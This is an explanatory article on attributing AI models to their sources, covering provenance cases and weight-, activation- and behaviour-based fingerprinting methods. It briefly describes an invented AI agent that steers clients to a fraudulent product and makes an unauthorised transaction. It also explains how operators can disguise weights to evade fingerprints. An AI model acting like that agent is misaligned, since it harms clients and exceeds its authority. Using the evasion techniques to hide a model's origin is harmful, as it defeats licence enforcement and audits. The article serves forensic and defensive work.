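# Behavioural evidence for model attribution: identifying an AI model from its inputs and outputs

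## What model attribution asks, and the two kinds of evidence

Model attribution means working out which AI model, or which model's descendant, produced an output or runs a service. Developers attempt it to enforce licences, customers to check that they are getting the model they pay for, and investigators to trace a model that someone has misused. The evidence can come from the model's weights or its behaviour. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine what it computes. Its behaviour is what it returns or does for given inputs. Whoever attempts the attribution is the defender, the known model is the source model, and the model of uncertain identity or origin is the suspect.

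In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer known as Fynn had routed the tool's traffic through a local proxy server and found a model identifier containing the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released its weights for anyone to download. According to the blog post *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5, and They Didn't Tell Anyone*, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then said that his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces for the model, and found it identical to Kimi's. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot's staff instead of Fynn. Cursor admitted the connection, which it had not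 disclosed to its customers, and Moonshot confirmed, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership.

A provenance record (a document, label, signature or log that ties a deployed model to its origin), rather than the model's weights or behaviour, exposed Cursor. Cursor soon blocked the kind of interception that revealed the record, which the previous version of Composer had also blocked. If Composer 2 had blocked it from the start, Moonshot would have had only the model's inputs and outputs as evidence.

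### Some vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). Some services return the logarithms of the token probabilities, called log-probabilities, alongside the text. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and less likely tokens have lower values.

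Most customers use a model through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, while the provider keeps everything else, including the weights. A provider can also change how a model behaves without altering its weights, most simply through a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies the user's input.

Other changes alter the weights. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to audit the copyright of language models, describes the common ones. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, such as 8 bits each instead of 32, which makes the model smaller and faster. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model to mimic it, and the student need not start from the teacher's weights.

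### Four claims that sound alike

"It's really Kimi underneath" could mean several different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Attributing a suspect model to a source could mean that the suspect runs the same weights as the source, whatever name or system prompt the seller adds. Composer 2 does not fit this definition. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on a large body of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward) that updated all the weights.

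It could mean that the suspect is a derivative, a model that inherits weights from the source. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of the source's weights. Composer 2 qualifies because, apart from some layers that Cursor added to speed the model up, its training started from Kimi's weights and adjusted them. There is some room for argument over "substantial", since a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, but the definition depends on inherited weights rather than the share of computing.

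A third possibility is that the suspect trained on the source's outputs, in which case the two models may have no weights in common. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN). In September it alleged that Moonshot had fed Claude more than 23 million user inputs between May and July, that DeepSeek had fed it 12.1 million in two weeks of July, and that both had trained on the replies (Dellinger, 2026, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims They Route Requests to Claude*). If the allegations are right, they establish distillation, but not that any of those companies' models is a copy or a derivative of Claude.

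A model can also be a derivative of one model and a student of another. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, list a distilled DeepSeek model among those derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. It started with Llama's weights and was then trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model.

The most demanding claim is that two services have the same hosted configuration. This means that they share the same weights, system prompt, settings that control how randomly the model picks its next token, and any system that looks up documents and adds them to the input. Two services with identical weights can answer quite differently if the other components differ. A customer who has paid for a particular service usually cares about the whole configuration. It is hard to check because, as *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) points out, a public API can hide the weights,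 tokenizer, system prompt, serving configuration and even the route a request takes from one provider to another.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) collected one-word answers to trivial requests, such as a random number between 1 and 100. The test detected no difference between the distribution of answers from a company's flagship service and that from an open-weight Qwen model. Shared weights would explain this result, but a light fine-tune might too, and the answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

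### Weights, behaviour and the cases in between

Weight-based evidence includes the stored weights, as well as activations and gradients, which can't be computed without them. Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer when a model runs on an input. Gradients, which a defender computes by working backwards through the model, measure how an error in the output would change if each weight moved slightly. Behavioural evidence covers the text a model returns, any probabilities that come with it, and its actions, such as the commands that a coding agent runs.

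Shao and colleagues sort methods into two classes by the defender's access to the suspect model. In white-box methods the defender can inspect the model's architecture and weights, and in black-box methods the defender can only send queries and look at the answers. They divide the white-box methods by whether the evidence comes from stored weights, activations or gradients. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses three classes: parameters, internal representations (both activations and gradients) and behaviour. For each class, it lists the source of the evidence and the required access separately.

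"White-box" describes a person's level of access to a model, not the kind of evidence they collect. Xu, Yue and colleagues recount that in January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the file-sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was one of Mistral's internal models. Anyone who downloaded it had white-box access, but someone who then only chatted with it and compared its replies with those of Mistral's models would still have been collecting behavioural evidence.

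A more useful test is whether someone without the suspect model's weights could have obtained the same evidence. This settles most unclear cases, including some published under the opposite label.

Log-probabilities are computed almost directly from the model's internals. In the notation of Xu, Yue and colleagues, the model's last step is softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the final activation h by a matrix W, adds b, and rescales the result into probabilities. Log-probabilities therefore carry much more detail about h than a single sampled word does. They still count as behaviour, because a service that offers them returns them to any customer. Shao and colleagues also classify methods that use them as black-box.

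"Refusal vectors" are weight-based evidence, although Xu and Sheng call them behavioural fingerprints because they stem from a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. To compute one, they feed the model thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at the last token of each, and average them separately for the two groups. They take the difference between the averages at each layer and combine the differences from the middle layers into a single vector, which they can compare with another model's. The method uses activations rather than the refusals themselves, so it needs full access to the model, which Xu and Sheng name as its most significant constraint.

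*READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations, but takes them from a separate language model as it processes text the suspect has written. It then uses those activations to guess the author. The defender needs no access to the suspect's internals, so this evidence is behavioural. ZeroPrint estimates how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input by comparing outputs, so its evidence is behavioural too, although Liu, Wang and colleagues group it with representations.

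Any customer can measure a model's response time. Many providers store their processing of recent prompts so that they can respond faster when a prompt is repeated. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used the resulting time differences to find evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, was a decoder-only Transformer, a design OpenAI had not made public. Timing is behavioural evidence, but it depends on the system serving the model as well as the model itself, so it reveals more about a hosted configuration than about weights. In *Time Will Tell* (2024), the correlation between the number of tokens a model produced and the time it took was at least 0.987 for models on a local machine, but only 0.370 for OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o.

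Tokenizer evidence needs similar care. Many services report how many tokens an input used, so a defender can compare those counts across a set of test texts. In August 2026, this comparison helped identify an anonymous model called Ox Alpha. Its tokenizer matched that of the GLM-5 family, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on all 95 test inputs, and Z.ai later confirmed that the model was its own GLM-5.3-Flash, according to 24 Канал's *Тепер ми знаємо, хто стояв за вірусною ШІ-моделлю Ox Alpha* (2026). But a match doesn't prove that two models share weights, because a developer can pair a published tokenizer with a model trained from scratch. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* reports that two models of the same named family need not share a tokenizer, so a mismatch doesn't rule out a relationship either. Moonshot's tokenizer test on Composer 2 likewise showed only that a Kimi base was likely,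 and Cursor's admission confirmed it.

### Fingerprints and planted signals

A fingerprint is a distinguishing feature that a model already has. A planted signal, or watermark, is one that somebody adds to trace the model later. For example, an owner might fine-tune a model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret phrase, and then try the phrase on suspect models.

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. One well-known method is called "instructional fingerprinting", but Liu, Wang and colleagues reclassify it as a watermark, and Shao and colleagues do the same with similar methods. Xu, Yue and colleagues call everything fingerprinting and distinguish "intrinsic" fingerprints from "invasive" ones. It's safer to ask whether anyone changed the model to create the signal.

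An owner can plant identifying evidence in either a model's weights or its behaviour. They can write a signal into the weights and look for it there, or train the model to give a secret reply and check for it through an API. Watermarks on generated text are different because they trace a passage rather than the model as a whole.

An owner has to plant a signal before releasing a model, whereas a defender can look for fingerprints in a model that is already released. Fingerprints give less certainty because there is no secret key to check. The defender has to compare the suspect model with known models and decide whether the resemblance is too strong to be chance.

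### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a test scores the similarity of two models from 0 to 1, and a defender uses it to compare a source model with four known derivatives and five unrelated models. The derivatives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The unrelated models score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the defender flags every model that scores above 0.45, they catch three of the four derivatives and wrongly flag one of the five unrelated models. The false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models wrongly flagged, is 20%.

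The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the defender's choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, comparing each of the 4 derivatives with each of the 5 unrelated models gives 4 × 5 = 20 comparisons. The derivative scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 0.95. Even with an AUC this high, one in five unrelated developers would be falsely accused at the chosen threshold.

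Now suppose a new suspect scores 0.3 against source model A, 0.2 against B and 0.1 against C. In a closed-set test, the defender assumes that the true model is on the list and so picks A. In an open-set test, the true model may be missing from the list, so the defender needs a way to answer "none of these". The threshold of 0.45 would give that answer here. Real investigations are nearly always open-set, because nobody has a list of every model.

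READER's results show how far these measures can diverge. Liu, Mu and colleagues tested it on 50 candidate models, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. From a single response, its AUC for telling one candidate from another averaged between 0.962 and 0.981, depending on the reader model, but it named the right candidate only 31.0% to 42.4% of the time. The number of candidates helps explain the gap. If the correct candidate outscores each of its 49 rivals 98% of the time, independently, it outscores all of them only about 37% of the time (0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 0.37). With 50 responses, accuracy rose to between 70% and 84%. The true author was always among the 50 candidates, so none of these figures covers the open-set case.

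Xu and Sheng considered that case for refusal vectors. Independently trained models had similarities below 0.1, while derivatives stayed above 0.47 even after someone had broken their safety training. Xu and Sheng suggested treating anything below 0.2 as unknown, which rejected all eight unrelated models they compared. But eight is a small sample, and they chose the threshold after seeing the scores, so the result is weak evidence about how often the rule would wrongly flag other unrelated models. The rule might also miss some derivatives, since a heavily pruned Llama derivative scored only about 0.3 against its siblings.

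## How a defender is left with inputs and outputs

Xu and Sheng could compute refusal vectors because they had the weights of every model they compared. A defender investigating a commercial service rarely has the suspect model's weights, and the less access they have to the model, the fewer tests they can run.

### Four levels of access

A defender who can download a model's weights can run every kind of test. They can compare the weights directly, or run the model and record its activations and gradients. Behavioural tests also work best with this access, because the defender chooses the system prompt, controls the randomness and can ask as many questions as their hardware allows.

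A defender who can reach a model only through an API can't run any test that requires the weights. If the API returns log-probabilities, the defender can still measure the model's output probabilities precisely. For example, if a model answers "7" to a one-word question 30% of the time, a single reply that lists the log-probability of "7" will show −1.20, the natural logarithm of 0.3.

A text-only API returns only the chosen word, so the defender has to estimate each answer's probability by repeating the question and counting the answers. If the model gives an answer 30% of the time, an estimate from 100 repetitions would usually fall between 21% and 39%, and halving that margin takes four times as many repetitions. An answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries would probably not appear at all in a sample of 100. Bruckner's comparison of one-word answers relies on this kind of counting.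 The defender can also try a secret phrase, time the replies and, where the service reports them, compare token counts.

Text output alone can give a person useful evidence of a model's origin. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to identify the public base models behind a set of anonymous fine-tuned models, using only the fine-tuned models' text output. Ties went to the contestant who had sent fewer queries. Several teams submitted automated statistical methods, but the most successful contestants worked by hand, noticing similarities between outputs and drawing up rules of thumb from the base models' public documentation.

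In the most limited case, a defender has only text or actions that someone else observed, such as a scam email or the commands an agent ran on a hacked server. They can't question the model and often don't know what prompt it was answering. They can still guess which model was responsible with a method like READER, look for a watermark in the text, or give similar prompts to candidate models and compare the results.

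| What the defender has | What they lose at this step | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Nothing | Compare weights, activations and gradients; run any behavioural test |
| API with log-probabilities | All tests on the weights and internal states | Choose questions and read token probabilities |
| Text-only API | Direct readings of probability | Choose and repeat questions; try secret phrases; measure timing |
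| Observed text or actions | Any chance to question the suspect | Analyse the sample; question candidate source models |

### The defender's asymmetry

These levels describe access to the suspect model. Access to the source model is usually much better, since the defender often owns it or can download it. In *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that the defender has the full source model but can only query the suspect. Shao and colleagues also assume that the auditor has full control of the source.

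Full access to the source model helps the defender write better questions for the suspect. ProFLingo, one method that Yang and colleagues examine, starts with an ordinary question such as "Where does the sun rise?" and a wrong answer, "North". The defender then searches for a string that makes the source give the wrong answer when it comes before the question. In each round, they use the source's gradients to find promising replacements for the tokens in the string, try a sample of them, and keep the one that makes "North" most likely. They then send the finished string to the suspect with the question. An unrelated model should still answer "East", so "North" is a sign of shared origin.

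After a search that needs gradients from the source model, a defender can test the suspect model using only its text output. However, the method takes a lot of computing time. For a small model with 7 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues put the time at 25.5 hours on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) for ProFLingo and 156 hours for a similar method called TRAP.

The suspect model's operator also has an advantage, because they control everything between the question and the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that the operator can fine-tune the model, give it a system prompt, and tell it what to reply when someone asks where it came from. A customer who suspects that one closed service is reselling another is worse off than either owner, because the customer can't inspect either model.

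### Why anyone would hide a model's origin

Yang and colleagues also reviewed the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Meta and the American research institute Ai2 set for their models and services. Nearly all of the terms forbid a third party from rebranding the model as its own. The exception is Ai2's OLMo series, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, though Ai2 does forbid rebranding its Tulu 2 series.

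Restrictions on commercial use vary more. Meta required any company whose products had over 700 million monthly users to request a special licence for Llama 2. Mistral did not let customers use its services for a third party's benefit without a separate contract. Ai2 asked for a report on the impact of any derivative. The review lists Anthropic as forbidding commercial use, but it cites the company's consumer terms, which are a poor guide to what business customers may do. All these terms date from early 2025 and may have changed since.

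Under terms like these, a company often breaks the licence just by renaming someone else's model, so it has a reason to hide the origin and the owner has a reason to look for it. But proving a model's origin doesn't prove wrongdoing, because OLMo's licence allows a new name, and a company may have a private agreement that outsiders don't know about. In Cursor's case, the hosting company Fireworks AI had arranged the commercial partnership with Moonshot, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

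A model's origin matters to its customers even when no licence is at stake. Georgia Tech, summarising its researchers' work on tracing models, notes that a commercial model may contain security flaws or hidden backdoors. Customers who don't know which model it came from can't tell whether a flaw in a public model affects them.

### How provenance records disappear

The simplest way to separate a model from its records is to rename it. A more thorough operator can also rename the parameters inside the file and instruct the model to claim another identity. Some developers leave the origin out of the model card, the page that describes a released model. Undisclosed resellers can also obscure the origin, since the customer sees only the name the last seller chose.

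A leak or theft leaves the defender with even fewer records. *iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, considers a thief who gets a company's private model through an insider or a security breach, then sells access to a copy through an API. The thief has good reason to remove anything that identifies the model, and can also alter its answers before the customer sees them.

A company can also run a renamed model entirely on its own machines. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility in a discussion of licence enforcement. With no API to query, the original model's owner can't run even a behavioural test unless some of the renamed model's outputs reach the public.

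### When behaviour becomes the main evidence

Even when the records are gone, a defender may have more than behaviour to go on, because someone can remove a model's name and history and still publish its weights.

In March 2026 Rakuten (2026), a Japanese technology company, released Rakuten AI 3.0 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The description on Rakuten's model card credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model. But Rakuten had published the model's files. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology blog, developers found within a day that the configuration file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3" and that the model's dimensions matched DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with public weights. KOCPC reports that Rakuten then added a notice file.

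The configuration file shows that the two models share an architecture, but a developer can train a known architecture from scratch, so the file doesn't show that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. Anyone who wants to settle that question can download both models and compare their weights without running either one.

Disguising the weights makes the comparison harder but doesn't rule it out. Yang and colleagues mention that an operator can rearrange a model's weights without affecting its performance. For example, suppose a tiny network computes 2·f(3x) + 5·f(4x), where f is a fixed function. Swapping the two terms gives the same output for every x, but the stored weights change from (3, 4) and (2, 5) to (4, 3) and (5, 2). Comparing the two files number by number would find no match. A better method would look for an ordering that makes the weights match, or compare quantities that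 reordering can't change.

In these cases, behaviour can supplement other evidence, such as code. In June 2024 a GitHub user raised concerns that a model called Llama3-V had copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model that interprets both images and text. Yang and colleagues recount that the two projects' code had a strikingly similar structure, with minor changes to variable names. Llama3-V could also recognise the Tsinghua Bamboo Characters, as MiniCPM could, a specialised task for which MiniCPM's developers had used in-house training data. This shared ability is unusually strong behavioural evidence because an independent developer would have had trouble getting the same data.

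A defender has to rely on behaviour only when they have neither a record they can trust nor access to the weights. If the weights are hidden, they can still use a good record, such as the model identifier that VentureBeat reported in Cursor's traffic.

Distillation also leaves a defender reliant on inputs and outputs. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's replies, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic could compare the two models' weights and still find no trace of it. The evidence would have to come from how Kimi behaves, or from records of how Moonshot trained it and whose accounts queried Claude.

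### Ways back to stronger evidence

A defender who starts an investigation with only inputs and outputs may be able to get more evidence. The easiest way is to ask the developer. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), this worked with Cursor once users pressed it to explain the references to Kimi. Particle.news reports that co-founder Aman Sanger said the company would be clearer about provenance in future. Cursor gave a credible answer partly because users already had evidence and Moonshot could contradict a false answer. A developer that had stolen a model would have less to gain from answering truthfully.

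If the operator refuses, a court could order it to hand over the weights. Xiong and colleagues consider this impractical, because someone could falsely claim to own a rival's model and use the lawsuit to steal it. In their proposed system, the judge can query the suspect model only through an API. A court could also keep the rival's model from the accuser by having a neutral expert compare the two sets of weights in confidence and report only the result, much as courts already let experts inspect secret source code. The accuser would probably still need enough evidence to persuade the court to order the comparison, and the model's behaviour may be the only evidence they have at that point.

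An investigator who can get hold of the machine may not need the operator's help. ZEN, which Oygenblik and colleagues built at Georgia Tech, recovers a model from a snapshot of a computer's memory taken while the model is running. Encrypting the model's files doesn't prevent this, because the computer has to decrypt them in memory to use them.

ZEN extracts the model's layers, their connections and its weights from the snapshot. It also recovers the program code in memory and picks out the parts that implement the model. In an example investigation of a drone's vision system, ZEN narrows 59,054 functions to 342. ZEN then compares the architecture and code with a library of known base models. It scored the drone's model 0.94 for similarity to YOLOv5, a public model for detecting objects in images. Finally, it works out how the recovered code differs from the base model and uses the differences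 to build a working copy for testing.

Oygenblik and colleagues tried ZEN on 7 base models and 14 customised versions. It matched all 21 to the right base, including one in which 83.3% of the functions had changed. The customised models scored an average of 0.72 against their own bases.

ZEN needs access that is much harder to get than an API key. The investigator must be able to copy the machine's physical memory without anyone tampering with the copy, and hardware memory encryption must not interfere. The prototype also needs a model that runs in Python on a common framework, with a known operating system and known graphics hardware. The largest model in the test had 8 billion parameters and ran on a machine with one GPU. By contrast, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, by rakuten-junliu, describes a compressed version of Rakuten AI 3.0 that ran on eight. A customer who can only send queries can't use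 ZEN. In Georgia Tech's summary, which describes ZEN as a way to identify "black-box" models, the term means models whose developers won't explain them.

The perfect score came from a closed-set test, in which every model had its base in the library. More importantly, ZEN's matching ignores the values of the weights. Oygenblik and colleagues count Llama 3 as a customised Llama 2 because the two have almost the same architecture and share some code, but Meta trained Llama 3 separately. A ZEN match is therefore good evidence that someone reused a design or its code, which may be enough for a software licence dispute, but it isn't evidence that one model inherited another's weights. ZEN does recover the weights, though, so an investigator could then compare them directly.

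### What investigators can conclude at each level

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out a process for investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, and ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of a GPU's memory come first, because the next request may overwrite them. A memory snapshot has to come from a running machine, so an investigator who arrives late may find nothing to copy. Logs last longer if the operator keeps them. The weights and training data are among the most stable evidence, but they usually stay with the developer, out of reach of the people the incident harmed.

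They illustrate the process with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's AI agent to advise its clients. Over several weeks, the agent steers the clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually carries out an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate.

The model's provider has white-box access and the training data, and it links the agent's behaviour to corrupted fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this conclusion as high confidence.

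The firm has "grey-box" access, meaning it has the prompts, logs and records of the agent's actions, but not the model. It can show that a suspicious document in the agent's database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its own policy checks ran as configured. This warrants medium confidence, because the firm has narrowed down the causes but can't look inside the model.

A regulator with black-box access starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to share. It can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic by studying a substitute model, but it can't tell whether the model itself or someone's input caused the behaviour. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model, so it can no longer test the version that did the harm. The regulator can therefore have only low confidence in its conclusion.

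These ratings are the authors' judgements about one fictional case, and they describe their process as a first scaffold, not yet tested on a body of real investigations. The case also involves finding what caused the behaviour, which is harder than identifying the model that was running. If the firm's logs contain a reliable model identifier, they might be enough to identify the model, though the cause would remain uncertain. The regulator has trouble with both questions, because a later match with the live service would identify the model running now, which may not be the one that did the harm.

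For an investigator in the regulator's position, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend saving the inputs and outputs, along with their times and any version number the service reports. They also recommend asking the provider for evidence before another update. There is no standard procedure for that request, so the answer depends largely on the provider's goodwill. The EU's AI Act will help in some cases, since it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents, but it doesn't yet define a way to prove which version of a model produced an output.

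## The view that only weights settle the matter

On one view, a model's answers can raise a suspicion about where it came from, and so give a reason to obtain its weights, but only the weights can confirm the suspicion. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) give the main argument for this view in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. They cite research in which models of different origins gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Two models can therefore behave alike without sharing any weights, whereas a close match between billions of weights is very hard to explain unless the models share an ancestor.

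### Why a chance match is so unlikely

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, and each step adjusts them slightly. Swapping two units inside the network doesn't change its errors, so training favours neither order, and the random initial order tends to persist. Fine-tuning starts from another model's trained weights and inherits the order of its units.

In *HuRef*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how similar a derivative's weights remain to the original model's. They treated all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between two lists, which is 100% when they point in the same direction and about 0% when they are unrelated. Ten derivatives of Meta's LLaMA-7B scored between 99.58% and 99.98% against it. Chinese-Alpaca scored lowest; its developers had enlarged the vocabulary and continued pretraining on 20 gigabytes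 of text in a new language. Four models that shared LLaMA-7B's architecture but were trained separately, including Meta's Llama 2, scored between 0.95% and 1.51%.

Training models on the same data doesn't make their weights similar. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets, and found a match only between models that shared a seed.

A thief also can't easily train away the weights' resemblance to the original model's. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty that pushed its weights away from their original direction. When the similarity had fallen to 97%, the model's average score on eight benchmarks was 40, compared with 63 for an ordinary fine-tune. At 87% similarity, the score was 33, which is close to guessing.

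### Disguised weights and HuRef's invariant terms

A thief who rearranges the weights instead of retraining them loses no performance. For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with hidden weights [[1,2],[3,4]] (one row per hidden unit) and output weights [5,6]. For the input (1,1), the hidden units give 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, and the output is 5×3 + 6×7 = 57.

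Swapping the two hidden units changes the hidden weights to [[3,4],[1,2]] and the output weights to [6,5]. Every number in the file has moved, but the same input still gives 6×7 + 5×3 = 57, and every other input also gives the same output as before.

Multiplying the output weights by the hidden weights gives the same result for both networks. The original gives (5×1 + 6×3, 5×2 + 6×4) = (23, 34), and the rearranged one gives (6×3 + 5×1, 6×4 + 5×2) = (23, 34), because each hidden unit adds the same amounts to the sums in either order. In a real network the hidden units also apply a non-linear function, so this product no longer predicts the output, but reordering the units still leaves the output unchanged.

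HuRef applies the same idea to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A thief can disguise a Transformer in three ways. The first is to shuffle hidden units, as above. The second is to shuffle the dimensions of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and shuffle the rest of the model to match. The third is to alter the attention matrices, which control how tokens influence one another. These matrices come in pairs (query with key, and value with output), and a change to one can cancel a change to the other.

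Zeng and colleagues compute three products for each layer they compare, and all three stay the same under any mixture of these disguises:

- X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ, from the query and key matrices
- X W_V W_O Xᵀ, from the value and output matrices
- X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ, from the two matrices on either side of the hidden units

X holds the embeddings of 4,096 tokens. Zeng and colleagues pick the rarest tokens that still occur in a large reference text, because later training should change their embeddings least. Each product is a 4,096 by 4,096 table for every model, so a defender can compare models of different sizes.

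These products separate models a little less cleanly than the raw weights do. Thirteen LLaMA derivatives scored between 82.6% and 99.97% against the original. Most pairs among 24 independently trained models scored close to zero, but two of Meta's OPT models, with 6.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, scored 46%, so a score well above zero does not prove descent.

### From similarity scores to a p-value

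Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a much simpler summary. They calculate the standard deviation (the spread) of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gives four curves that run from the first layer to the last. They rescale each curve to remove differences in overall size, then correlate it with the matching curve from the other model. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to fit.

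Reordering a matrix doesn't change its spread, so swapping units doesn't affect this test. But a thief could scale up the query weights in some layers and scale down the key weights to compensate, which would distort both curves without changing the output. Yoon and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable for models with under a billion parameters.

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, produces a probability instead of a similarity score. It takes the tokens that both models' vocabularies share and finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. It then finds the reordering of dimensions closest to that rotation and scores how close the two are. A perfect match scores n, where n is the number of dimensions in each embedding.

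For any one ordering chosen in advance, the chance that unrelated models score c or more is roughly e^(−c²/2). MDIR picks the best of all n! possible orderings, so it multiplies by n! to allow for the extra chances:

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

In one test, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of a small Qwen model, gave it a different tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion more tokens. With n = 896, n! is about 10^2,258, so a score had to exceed about 102 to count as evidence. After 1.6 billion tokens the score was 94.5, which was not significant. By the end it was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10^−20,806.

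That figure is the chance of a match this close if the two models had started from unrelated random weights. It isn't the chance that a developer is innocent, and it doesn't account for human error, such as comparing the wrong file.

MDIR can also show how someone built a derivative. It found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's technical report describes. It found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. A negative result is less conclusive, because a thief can defeat the first step by rotating the embeddings instead of reordering them. The defender then has to compare the other matrices, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might still evade detection.

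### Activations are weaker evidence

REEF needs the weights of both models, but only to compute the activations it compares. The defender runs both models on the same prompts, typically 200, and records their activations. For each model, REEF makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts. It then measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tables are the same size even if the models aren't, and reordering a model's units doesn't affect them.

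Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that the activations of unrelated models also score as highly similar. Some of this similarity is a statistical artefact. With 200 prompts and 8,192 activations per prompt, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, and a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven models that Tang and colleagues class as unrelated had an average similarity of 0.69. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training seems to make activations more alike. One Qwen3 base model scored as more similar to a Qwen2.5 base model (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

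Activations, like answers, can converge in models with no common ancestor, so the case for weight-based evidence is strongest for the weights themselves. Zhang and Goldstein's results fit this pattern. Their study compared five methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues built from 149 models (seven base models and their variants).

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derivatives caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
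|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Aligned weight matrices | 1.000 | 100% |
| Attention spread | Spread of attention weights by layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient fingerprint | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |

Zhang and Goldstein were testing their own method against its rivals, but the gap between the top three and the other two is large.

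### Newer methods

TrFP, Tang and colleagues' alternative to REEF, tracks how a model's activations change from layer to layer. It records how strongly each layer changes them, how that change differs from the previous one, and how far they have moved from where they started. Tang and colleagues plotted these paths for 56 models from seven families, and found that derived models generally stayed close to their source models and that the families separated from one another.

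*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs only the stored weights. It takes one matrix from each layer, the "gate" that controls how much of each hidden unit's signal passes on, breaks it down into independent directions and estimates how many matter. Four equally strong directions count as four, while one strong direction and three negligible ones count as about one. The method then divides the layers into eight groups, from first to last, averages the estimates in each group, and correlates one model's eight averages with another's.

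In 29 comparisons, the nine related pairs scored at least 0.97. Six more pairs, most of them involving pruning, quantization or distillation, scored at least 0.91, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. The separation is clear, but there were only 14 unrelated pairs. A fingerprint of eight numbers also carries far less information than billions of weights, so a chance match is much more plausible.

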